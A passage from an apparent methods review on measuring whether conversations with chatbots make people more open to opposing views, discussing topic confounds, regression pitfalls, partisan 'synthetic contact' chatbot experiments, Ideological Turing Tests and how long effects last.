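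Software then averaged each message-level feature over the whole conversation, so a chat in which 3 of 10 messages contain a hedge scores 0.3. It also calculated a slope, which shows whether the feature became more or less common as the chat went on. The full list had up to 141 numbers per conversation, and a regression combined them:

predicted final rating = constant + b₁ × feature₁ + b₂ × feature₂ + ...

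An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients (the b's) that make the squared errors as small as possible. With 141 features and only 542 conversations, it would pick up many patterns that exist by chance. Zhou and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimises this instead:

sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared coefficients

The second term is a penalty, and the researchers choose its weight, α. A feature gets a large coefficient only if the larger coefficient reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty.

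For comparison, the researchers trained neural models to learn which patterns in the words themselves go with high ratings. One used GloVe embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Another was Longformer, a language model built for long texts.

Across all topics, the three models looked about equally good. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.39 for GloVe, 0.37 for Longformer and 0.38 for the feature-based model. The feature-based model's correlation rose to 0.45 when it had separate numbers for the participant's messages and the other speaker's. None of the models was very accurate. The feature-based model's predictions missed by 1.44 points on average (1.42 with the separate numbers), while guessing the overall average every time would have missed by 1.62.

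### Recognising the topic instead of the conversation

The models' results look similar when the topics are combined, but they differ when each topic has its own row. The last column shows results for GPT-4o, which was given only instructions and the transcript and was not trained on the ratings.

| Spearman correlation | GloVe | Longformer | Feature-based model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics together | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
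| Brexit | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Vaccination | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Veganism | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Within a single topic, the two trained neural models could barely distinguish participants who gave high ratings from those who gave low ones. An invented example with two topics and eight people shows how the models could still perform well overall.

| Topic | Actual final ratings | Predicted ratings |
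|---|---|---|
| Veganism | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Brexit | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

This model has learned to predict a 5 for transcripts containing "cows" and a 4 for those containing "Brussels", regardless of how the conversation went. People who discussed veganism gave higher ratings on average, so the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across all eight people is 0.45. Within either topic, the predictions are identical and can't rank anybody. Real models' predictions vary a little from one transcript to the next, which is why their correlations within topics scatter around zero.

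Zhou and colleagues conclude that the neural models had taken this shortcut, and a correlation of 0.39 is hard to explain otherwise. The result is a topic confound, a pattern that appears only because debates on different topics have different average ratings. It would have been useful to include a model that always predicts the topic's average rating, since any model that can't beat it has learned nothing useful about the conversations.

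On veganism, average error would have hidden how much worse the GloVe model was than the feature-based model at ranking people. The GloVe model missed by only 1.08 points on average, compared with 1.45 for the feature-based model. Ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of 1.34, so a model that always guesses near the average is seldom far off.

GPT-4o's results don't fit this explanation. It had no ratings from which to learn the topics' averages, yet it did as well as the feature-based model on Brexit and hardly better than chance on vaccination. Showing it one example with its rating lowered its overall correlation to 0.11, and showing it five lowered it to zero. Uneven results across topics are therefore a reason to suspect that a model has used a shortcut, but they don't prove it.

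The feature-based model largely avoided this problem because most of its features, such as thanks and questions, can occur in a chat about any topic. The number of geographical terms, one of the model's ten most important features, is a likely exception. People who discuss Brexit can hardly avoid naming countries, so the feature's coefficient may reflect the topic more than the value of mentioning places.

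### Why a final rating is not an effect

Even from a model that passes the test within topics, a designer may learn little about a conversation's effect. Zhou and colleagues print part of a vaccination chat in which the participant praises compulsory vaccination and writes that people who don't comply must stay away from society. The participant's final rating was 3. A reader of the chat could have guessed that the rating would be low, but not whether it had risen from 1, fallen from 5 or stayed the same.

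A final rating is the first rating plus the change, so a feature related to either one can predict it. Suppose Martin and three other participants discuss veganism, and the model uses the number of questions each of them asks.

| Participant | Questions asked | First rating | Final rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 1 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Helen | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
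| Ruth | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Omar and Ruth, who asked many questions, averaged 5.5 in their final ratings, and Martin and Helen averaged 4. A model trained on final ratings would learn that questions go with openness, and its predictions would be right. But Omar and Ruth were already 3 points ahead before the chat and did not change, while Martin and Helen rose by an average of 1.5 points. A designer who used the model's result to build a bot that draws out more questions would be copying the two conversations that had no effect.

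People's first ratings probably account for most of the differences in their final ratings in the real data too. Most people in the experiment by Farag and colleagues did not change their good-reasons rating, and the changes with the argument bot had a standard deviation of only about 0.8. The final ratings that Zhou and colleagues predicted had a standard deviation of at least about 1.6, because a standard deviation can't be smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. Ratings of general humility were even steadier, with a correlation of 0.90 between first and final ratings in the control group of Mahjabin and Baten.

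Final ratings can show an effect when researchers randomly assign people to conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared British adults' final opinions this way and found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive than a static message written by AI. In the data Zhou and colleagues used, people chose their own words, so those who asked questions may have had different starting points from those who didn't.

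### Coefficients with unexpected signs

Several of the model's coefficients would be strange if treated as advice. To find out which features mattered most, Zhou and colleagues shuffled each feature's values among the conversations and measured how much worse the predictions became. The most important feature was the score GPT-4 gave for argument quality. Its coefficient was negative (−0.203), so a higher score lowered the predicted final rating.

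The researchers point out that the coefficient is close to zero, but its size depends on the units. Most conversations had marks between 3 and 7.5, and moving across that range lowers the predicted rating by 4.5 × 0.203, or about 0.9 points. A better reason for caution is that the mark predicted almost nothing by itself (a correlation of 0.01). It was useful only in combination with other features, so its coefficient describes what argument quality adds after accounting for those features.

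One explanation is that the mark covers both speakers. Participants tended to mainly ask questions in conversations marked 3 or 4, and to argue back in those marked 7 or more. Someone who defends meat-eating skilfully raises the mark, and may well have started with a low opinion of vegans' reasons. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who ask questions may come to understand the other side better, but may also have been more open-minded to begin with. The final ratings can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

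Zhou and colleagues then read many of the highly marked conversations. When the participant's final rating was 1 or 2, the wizard or chatbot had usually given weak arguments and seldom challenged the participant. When it was 6 or 7, the arguments were longer, more varied and more convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that the bot's arguments matter a great deal. That is plausible, but they again grouped participants by final rating, and someone who starts at 6 may also be easier to have a good discussion with.

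Hedging had two coefficients with opposite signs. One feature recorded whether a message contained any hedge from a list of mostly formal words such as "likely", and its coefficient was −1.731. The other counted hedges from a longer list, which shares words with the first but adds conversational phrases such as "I guess", and its coefficient was +0.735. Suppose every message in a chat contains one hedge that is on both lists. Compared with a chat that has no hedges, and with everything else equal, the predicted rating changes by:

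−1.731 + 0.735 = −1.0

With three such hedges in every message, it changes by:

−1.731 + 3 × 0.735 = +0.5

Zhou and colleagues think the two lists may capture different kinds of uncertainty. The features also overlap (their correlation is 0.55), and when two features rise and fall together, a regression has little information to separate their contributions. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that one hedge does harm and three do good. Neither list records why somebody hedged. Someone who writes "I guess" could be receptive, conceding the point, or no longer paying attention.

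These coefficients also combine the participant's words with the bot's, but a designer controls only the bot's. Farag and colleagues looked only at the wizards' words, and at changes in the rating, which is closer to what a designer needs. The two sets of figures are in different units, so only their signs and rough strength are worth comparing.

| Feature | Coefficient for the final rating (both speakers' words) | Correlation with change (wizards' words) |
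|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge | −1.731 | 0.03 |
| Negative words | −1.383 | −0.02 |
| Positive words | 1.055 | 0.18 |
| "I", "me" and similar | 0.673 | −0.09 |

Only positive words look promising in both columns, and their correlation with change has borderline statistical significance. Hedges and negative words have the largest coefficients in the table but almost no relation to change.

### Checks to run before trusting a feature

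The table by topic is the easiest check to copy. A stricter version trains the model on two topics and tests it on the third, so it can't have learned the third topic's average. The same reasoning applies to the chat partner. If people who talked to wizards gave higher ratings than people who talked to the Wikipedia bot, a model could predict ratings well by detecting the bot's clumsy sentences.

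The next check adjusts for the first rating, as in a comparison of two groups, but with the feature in place of the group and a separate constant for each topic. The feature's coefficient then shows whether it predicts final ratings among people who gave the same first rating on the same topic. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for both the issue and the first attitude. If a model with the transcript predicts no better than one with only the first rating and the topic, the transcript adds nothing to the prediction. When first ratings are missing, an analyst can give the model only the participant's opening message, written before the bot has argued for anything. If its predictions are nearly as good as with the whole transcript, they mostly reflect the views people started with.

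Analysts can also predict the change score, but the correlations will probably be much lower because more than half of the changes are zero. Regression to the mean can also mislead them, because any feature that is more common among people with low first ratings will seem to predict improvement. The regression that includes the first rating is therefore the better main analysis.

*The AI's Poker Face* examines whether a language model's statements in spoken conversations with 616 people about feminism were associated with changes in their opinions. Social sycophancy, an accommodating manner toward the user, affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with opinion change. It was also nearly universal, so it was unlikely to explain why some people changed their opinions and others didn't.

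Data with several conversations per person would help control for lasting differences between people. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,080 conversations that 770 Italian adults held with language models over four weekly sessions. An analyst could test whether the same person reports more opinion change after the sessions in which they ask more questions. A naturally curious person is curious every week, so curiosity alone could not produce that pattern. But participants may ask more questions when a topic already interests them, or when a conversation is already changing their mind.

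Researchers can only establish whether a feature of the conversation affects final ratings by varying that feature at random. To test hedging, they can write two system prompts that differ in a single instruction and randomly assign one to each participant's chatbot, much as in the experiments on blunt and receptive bots. They can't assign Martin to be curious, but they can ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to pose at least three questions to the bot, then compare the two halves, whether or not everyone did as asked.

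### Scoring humility in what people write

*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge open-minded wording directly, then follows up the correlations with an experiment. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label political posts as humble (1), neutral (0) or arrogant (−1), and checked its labels against 359 Reddit posts that three people had labelled by hand.

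The task is hard even for people. Before discussing their differences, the human labellers had an average kappa of 0.63, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For respectful engagement with other perspectives, the label closest to openness as defined here, kappa was only 0.38. GPT-4.1 labelled about 40% of each of the humble and arrogant groups of posts as neutral.

D'Alonzo and colleagues first found that people wrote more humbly in forums where others did. The coefficient for the forum was 0.56 with nothing else in the regression, and it fell by about a third, to 0.38, after they adjusted for who was writing, the topic and the tone of the preceding comments. They still did not treat the remaining association as proof of cause and effect.

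In the experiment that followed, 355 people discussed abortion, climate change or immigration with a bot that was randomly assigned to be humble, neutral or arrogant. People wrote more humbly with humble bots and more arrogantly with arrogant ones. A participant's wording is therefore partly a response to the bot, so it isn't a pure measure of what the person was like beforehand. It still gives some information about that, because people who had rated themselves as humbler at the start also wrote more humbly.

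Half of the design tested a nudge. When a participant's draft was not humble, GPT-4.1 suggested improvements, and the participant could accept them, adapt them or post the original. The nudge raised the humility of people's posts by about 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1, but did not change how humble they said they were. D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that people may be slow to notice a change in themselves, or may not think their behaviour toward bots counts.

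Some of the increase in humility in the posts may come from GPT-4.1 rather than the participants. GPT-4.1 wrote the suggestions, participants could post them unchanged, and GPT-4.1 then scored the posts. A better test would have human judges score what the same people later write without help, without knowing which group each writer was in.

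## Testing whether the change reaches behaviour and lasts

Nearly all the effects described so far are changes in what people ticked or typed within minutes of a conversation. Anyone considering offering such a chatbot to the public would also want to know whether Martin will now sit down with a vegan, whether he could explain why people give up milk, and whether he will still think better of vegans' reasons next week. Few experiments go that far. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) went further than most, with five studies of 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans.

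### A chatbot that stands in for the other party

The chatbot in these studies speaks as a typical member of the party the participant opposes. Participants ask it how the other party thinks about the environment or immigration, and it answers without trying to win an argument. The researchers call this synthetic contact, after the old idea in psychology that prejudice falls when members of different groups meet.

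The first system prompt was a few sentences long and did little more than assign the model a party. For the last two studies, the researchers also told the chatbot to admit it was a bot, concede where its party gets things wrong, and be warm and self-deprecating. Few real partisans talk like that, so those two studies test a courteous representative of the other party more than a typical one.

#### How badly people want to avoid the conversation

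In the first study, 608 people repeatedly chose between two unpleasant tasks. One was a three-minute conversation about immigration with a member of the other party, who would be a live person for about half the participants and an AI for the rest. The other was to spend some minutes writing about their own death. The writing task started at 10 minutes, and its length changed after each choice until the researchers had found the point at which the two tasks seemed equally bad. Participants had to do whatever they picked in the last round, which gave them a reason to choose honestly. (Lira Luttges and colleagues write that the task became longer whenever somebody chose the conversation. That would lead away from the break-even point, so anyone copying the method should shorten the task instead.)

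On average, three minutes with a human opponent seemed as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with the AI as bad as 5.06. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant was only slightly more reluctant to face a human. Most of the difference in averages came from a minority who would spend a long time thinking about death to avoid a human opponent.

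#### Better beliefs from an inaccurate guide

In the second study, 500 people rated statements such as "I am concerned about wasting the resources of our planet" from 1 to 5 and guessed how a typical member of the other party would rate them. They then questioned the chatbot for ten minutes and guessed again. The researchers also gave the chatbots the same statements, to see how well they represented real voters.

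| | Average guess beforehand | Chatbot's position | Opponents' real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats guessing about Republicans | 2.16 | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| Republicans guessing about Democrats | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.15 |

Both chatbots were more extreme than the voters they represented, by more than half a standard deviation. The Republican chatbot expressed less concern about the environment than real Republicans did, and the Democratic one expressed more than real Democrats. But Democrats had initially underestimated Republicans' concern so much that even the exaggerated Republican chatbot was closer to the truth than their guesses. Those guesses became 0.63 points more accurate on average.

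Republicans' guesses improved by only 0.16 points. Their average guess was already closer to the truth than their chatbot was, but individual guesses could still improve because some were far too high and others far too low. The typical Republican's guess missed by 0.70 points, while the chatbot missed by 0.43. Such a chatbot could teach something false to a group that was already well informed, so researchers should compare the group's errors with the chatbot's before they run the study. This study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from people guessing more carefully the second time.

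#### Warmth against two controls

The third study had two comparison groups, one to control for talking to a chatbot and one for the time spent. The researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to spend ten minutes talking with the Republican chatbot, debating with another chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, or playing the arcade game Space Invaders. The groups then rated Republicans at 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1, respectively, on the feeling thermometer. The Republican chatbot's standardized effect was 0.58 against the pet debate and 0.59 against the game, so talking to a chatbot did not by itself make participants warmer toward Republicans.

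But neither control mentioned politics, so a demand effect could explain part of the difference, as with the holiday chat in the experiment by Farag and colleagues. After exclusions for reasons such as switching browser tabs during the task, the Republican group had 198 people and the control groups had 244 and 237. If all three started out equal, the Republican group lost about 53 people and the controls about 7 and 14. The people who remained in the Republican group may have been more tolerant to begin with, and the study took no ratings before the chat that could show whether they were.

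Lira Luttges and colleagues think the chatbot worked more by contradicting stereotypes than by being friendly. They had a language model score all the conversations from 1 to 5 on how far the bot contradicted common stereotypes of its group. Across the three studies with a pet debate, the party chatbots averaged 2.83 and the pet chatbots 1.33. The scoring instructions weaken this comparison because they require a 1 for any conversation in which the bot represents no group, which includes the debates about cats and dogs.

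A better argument comes from the third study, where the Republican chatbot produced more warmth than the pet debater even though the language model rated it less empathic and about equally friendly. But corrected beliefs can't fully explain the warming either. In the second study, Democrats whose guesses improved more also warmed more (a correlation of 0.22), but the two were unrelated among Republicans, who still warmed to Democrats by about 3.5 points.

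#### Choosing to meet a real opponent

Of these experiments, the fourth study comes closest to measuring behaviour. In it, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes with either the other party's chatbot or the pet debater. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for three minutes, and did what they had chosen. Of those who had talked to the other party's chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group.

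The chatbot therefore changed the choice of about 6 people in 100. The odds of choosing the conversation were 1.33 times as high after the chatbot as in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.71. Since 61% of the control group chose the conversation, that interval corresponds to an increase of 1 to 12 percentage points, so the effect may be too small to matter or quite useful.

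It is also unclear what the choice means. Someone might pick the conversation out of curiosity, or to give a real opponent the arguments they had just practised on a bot. The partners could help to settle this by rating how well the other person listened, without knowing which chatbot that person had talked to. This is worth checking because in Hruschka and Appel's study, the receptive wording that people picked up from their listening bot did not carry over to a new exchange.

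### Writing the other side's arguments

Martin could raise his good-reasons rating without being able to name one reason. The Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to pass for someone who holds the opposing view, would expose this.

Brand and colleagues recruited 600 people, 100 on each side of veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination. Participants imagined chatting with someone from each side and wrote three reasons each person might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the arguments, from 1 to 7. Ten raters from each side saw each argument, without knowing which side its writer was on.

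An imitation passes if people who actually hold the view agree with it at least as much as they agree, on average, with arguments from their own side. The researchers rounded this average to a whole number to set the pass mark, and also tried a fixed pass mark of 6 ("agree").

| Writers and the side they imitated | Average for real arguments | Average for imitations | Passed | Passed with fixed mark |
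|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

The averages are more informative than the pass rates. Non-vegans gave their own side's arguments an average rating of 4.49, which rounded down to a pass mark of 4, meaning "neither agree nor disagree". Vegans could therefore pass without persuading anybody. If the average had been slightly higher, the pass mark would have been 5 and fewer than 71% would have passed. It would also help to know how often genuine arguments reach the pass mark, since many must fall below their own average.

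#### Does passing go with being open?

People who passed were more likely than those who failed to credit their opponents with good reasons, and less likely to call them ignorant or immoral. On Brexit the difference was tiny. Of those who passed, 41% disagreed or strongly disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

On veganism, the size of the difference depends on the pass mark. With the fixed mark, 44% of those who failed and 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral. With the mark based on real arguments, the figures were 56% and 58%.

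The reason may be that non-vegans passed the fixed mark more than twice as often as vegans did. If non-vegans also judge vegans less harshly than vegans judge them, passing will be associated with kinder judgements simply because it indicates which side someone is on. The analysis Brand and colleagues describe does not adjust for this. The problem is the same as the topic confound, but with sides instead of topics. The test is therefore good evidence of whether people know the other side's arguments, but much weaker evidence of whether they respect the people who make them, since someone may be able to recite the opposing case and still despise those who believe it.

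#### Using the test after a chatbot conversation

Brand and colleagues suggest that the test could measure whether an intervention works, but they have not used it that way. In a chatbot study, Martin would either talk to the chatbot or do a control task, then write three reasons a vegan might give. Vegans would rate his reasons without knowing which he had done. Researchers should keep the original wording, which asks what the other person might say, because asking for the best reason would test skill at argument instead.

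With 300 participants, three reasons each and ten ratings per reason, the study needs 9,000 ratings. Each rater in the original study rated 60 arguments for £1.75, so the 150 raters needed here would cost about £260 before the recruitment site's fees. The average rating is a better outcome measure than the pass rate because it doesn't depend on rounding and distinguishes an argument that narrowly fails from one that vegans find absurd.

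The topic has to leave room for improvement. Non-vegans' imitations already scored within 0.2 points of real vegans' arguments on average, so a chatbot could hardly raise that score. Vaccination, with gaps of 0.57 and 0.75, is a more promising topic.

Martin might also pass the test by repeating what the bot told him five minutes earlier. A comparison group that reads a page of arguments would show whether the conversation taught him more than reading would have, and a second test a month later would show whether he still remembers what he learned.

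### Measuring what people write in a discussion

Researchers can also measure how people behave in an ordinary discussion, without setting them a test. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, counted the different arguments people used. British participants in groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the chat with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. After 2, 5 and 8 minutes, it posted an argument that nobody had mentioned, beginning with "Have you considered".

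The researchers deleted the bot's messages and had GPT-4o mark which arguments from the list appeared in each remaining comment. Two researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with GPT-4o on 80%. In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot used an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on whether it appeared as a moderator or a participant, compared with 15.4 in groups without it. Labelling the bot as an AI made no significant difference.

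The one or two extra arguments are fewer than the three the bot had shown everyone. They may therefore all come from participants' replies to the bot, since even a reply that dismisses an argument mentions it. Recounting without the arguments the bot had raised in each group would show whether it prompted people to think of others. Participants noticed more new arguments when the bot was present, but did not rate the range of viewpoints as wider. In the second experiment, they felt they had less opportunity to take part, and in most versions they also found the discussion less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's interruptions didn't always fit the conversation.

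Counting arguments measures breadth, whereas the codebook that D'Alonzo and colleagues wrote for political posts is meant to capture attitude. Labellers looked for four signs of humility and three of arrogance, and counted a post as humble if it had more signs of humility than of arrogance. By far the most common sign of humility, found in 54 of the 359 posts, was stating an opinion as one's own without contempt, as in "I think a split in the party might be the only possible outcome". Respectful engagement with a different perspective appeared in only 11 posts.

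A chatbot could therefore raise the overall humility score by getting people to write "I think" more often. Researchers interested in openness should count respectful engagement separately. They would need more posts and better agreement between labellers than this study had.

What people write may not match how they see themselves. In the experiment by D'Alonzo and colleagues, suggested rewordings made people's posts humbler without changing their self-ratings. *Search or Chat?* found that, among people who used a chatbot to learn about a debated topic, those who rated themselves humbler expanded their arguments less and showed less critical reasoning. This finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it is a good reason to collect self-ratings and also assess what people write.

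### What is left after a week or a month

The fifth study by Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether the warmth lasts. In it, 1,104 Democrats rated Republicans, talked for five minutes to either the Republican chatbot or the pet debater, and rated Republicans again. The Republican chatbot's advantage was 9.75 points on the thermometer (d = 0.46). Among the 924 who returned a week later, the advantage had shrunk to 1.03 points (d = 0.05), which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 2.47 points, so at most about a quarter of the effect remained.

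Many ratings a week later were at or near zero, which can make averages misleading. The researchers therefore also ranked participants from coldest to warmest and compared the ranks. In that analysis, about 21% of the effect remained, and this remainder was statistically significant.

#### Where the pooled 0.12 comes from

Lira Luttges and colleagues also report a one-week effect of 0.12, which combines this study with a follow-up of 543 people from the third one. It is an average that gives the more precise estimate more weight. The fifth study's follow-up was larger and more evenly divided between groups, so it gets about two-thirds:

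0.67 × 0.11 + 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.12

The fifth study's effect is 0.11 before adjusting for first ratings and 0.05 after, because the people who came back from the chatbot group had started out slightly warmer toward Republicans. The researchers had to use the unadjusted figure because the third study had no first ratings. Using 0.05 with the same weights would lower the pooled effect from 0.12 to about 0.08, and giving the adjusted estimate the greater weight its precision justifies would lower it further. The pooled 0.12 is significant (its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.23), but part of it comes from the difference in first ratings.

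The remaining warmth was greater among the more extreme half of participants (pooled effect 0.26). This would be welcome if true, since they are the people it is most important for such chatbots to reach. But in the fifth study, the planned test of whether the effect depended on extremity was not significant (p = 0.11).

#### Follow-ups compared

| Study | Delay | Outcome | Share of the effect left |
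|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | 1 week | Warmth toward the other party | 11% (21% using ranks) |
| Mahjabin and Baten | 14 days | General intellectual humility | About 100% |
| *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* | About 2 weeks | Warmth toward someone who disagrees | Detectable after debating, not after writing |
| | | Own position | Smaller but still significant |
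| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | At least 4 weeks | Gap in warmth between the parties | None detectable |
| | | Perceived distance from own party | 73%, after a disagreeing ally |
| Walter | About 29 days | Own position on Ukraine | Still significant |
| Argyle and colleagues (gun laws) | Nearly 3 months | Democratic reciprocity | None detectable |

"None detectable" doesn't mean zero, and the 100% figure is also uncertain, because Mahjabin and Baten's interval for how much the effect shrank includes a loss of about half. But even if only half of the humility effect survived, that would be more than the warmth study's most favourable estimate of a quarter, so the difference between the two is probably real.

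It is harder to say why, but what people encounter between surveys may explain some of the difference. A Democrat who warms to Republicans on Monday will see a week of news about Republican politicians before the follow-up, while very little in an ordinary week is likely to challenge the idea that one's beliefs may be wrong. General humility was also very stable without any intervention, so once a conversation had changed people's answers, there may have been little to change them back.

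Mahjabin and Baten attribute their result to the lesson itself, in which people worked through scenarios and invented their own examples. But the questionnaire covered the same ideas as the lesson, so people may just have remembered which answers were good. Walter's result is less open to this problem because he disguised the follow-up.

Changes in position may last because they rest on information. Someone who learns a new fact about Ukraine still knows it a month later, and Walter found that people who said they had learned something changed their positions more. But if the party chatbot worked by correcting beliefs, the same reasoning would predict that the warmth it produced would last too. Lira Luttges and colleagues' fifth study did not ask people to guess the other party's views again after a week. If the corrected guesses had lasted while the warmth faded, that would have shown that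 information alone is not enough to keep people warm toward the other party.

Changes in position and in warmth are best compared within a single study, where the participants, topic and delay are the same for both. In the experiment that turned the Ideological Turing Test into a game, 203 students argued for their own side or the opposite one, either in a live debate with another student or in writing. At the follow-up, students who had argued the opposite side still held positions closer to it in both formats, but the extra warmth was still detectable only among the debaters. This supports the idea that warmth is less durable than a change in position.

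The comparison between debating and writing is weaker evidence that debate makes warmth last. Only 50 students did the writing version, so a real effect could have gone undetected. They also did it in autumn 2024, around the US presidential election, which may have made them feel less warmly about their opponents. The debates had taken place in the previous academic year.

None of the follow-ups in the table repeated the good-reasons rating, so we don't know how long openness lasts. To find out, researchers should ask about good reasons, warmth and position together before the conversation, straight after it and about a month later.

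### People who are not paid to stay

Participants in these experiments receive money for finishing, and some lose it if they stop. Martin would have no such incentive to keep talking to a chatbot on a news site, and could close the window as soon as it mentioned calves. In the avoidance study, the typical participant found three minutes with the other party's chatbot about as unpleasant as three minutes of thinking about death. Only 20% to 36% of the students in the debating game said they would do it again without compensation, with no detectable difference between debating and writing.

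The people who volunteer may need the chatbot least. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot called "Hear the other side" probably already thinks opposing views are worth hearing, and may start with a good-reasons rating of 6. A study that recruits only volunteers could find a small effect because they have little room to improve. Without a control group, researchers could also credit the chatbot with openness the volunteers already had.

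The usual remedy is to offer the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. If the offer changes nothing for those who ignore it:

effect of the offer = share who use the chatbot × average effect on users

If 30% of the people offered a chatbot use it and their ratings rise by 0.4 points, the average rise across everyone offered it is 0.12 points. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the share who use the chatbot, so this study would need about 11 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.3²) as one in which everybody uses it. That helps to explain why researchers pay people to stay in a study.

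Field evidence is scarce. In the eight-week experiment, an AI assistant sometimes brought up universal basic income during ordinary use. This had little effect on political views, but the experiment tested persuasion, not openness.

Classrooms avoid part of the problem, because a teacher can ask a whole class to take part. The best-known tool for this is Sway, a chat platform by the philosophers Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella of Carnegie Mellon University. It pairs students who disagree, and an AI guides their discussion. They present it in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* as a way to help students who are reluctant to voice their views in class. EdScoop's *Universities test AI as debate aid for controversial topics* reported that about 3,000 students at 30 institutions were trying it on subjects such as racism, immigration and Israel.

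Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that more than 80 universities use Sway, and that there were significant shifts in students' openness and understanding after they used the app. Heterodox Academy supports Sway, so it is not a neutral source. The shifts also need the same comparison as Martin's +2, since students may become more open just by taking a course about contentious issues. And because each student talks to another student, any benefit may come from talking to a real opponent while the AI keeps the discussion civil.

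A university could test this cheaply. It could randomly assign seminar groups to use Sway in either the third or the ninth week of term, then survey all of them in the eighth. Every student would get to use the app, and the later groups would serve as the control. The survey could include the good-reasons rating and ask students to write three arguments for the side they reject, which supporters of that side would then rate. Because students in the same seminar influence one another, the analysis would have to treat each group as a unit, so the university would need a few dozen groups.
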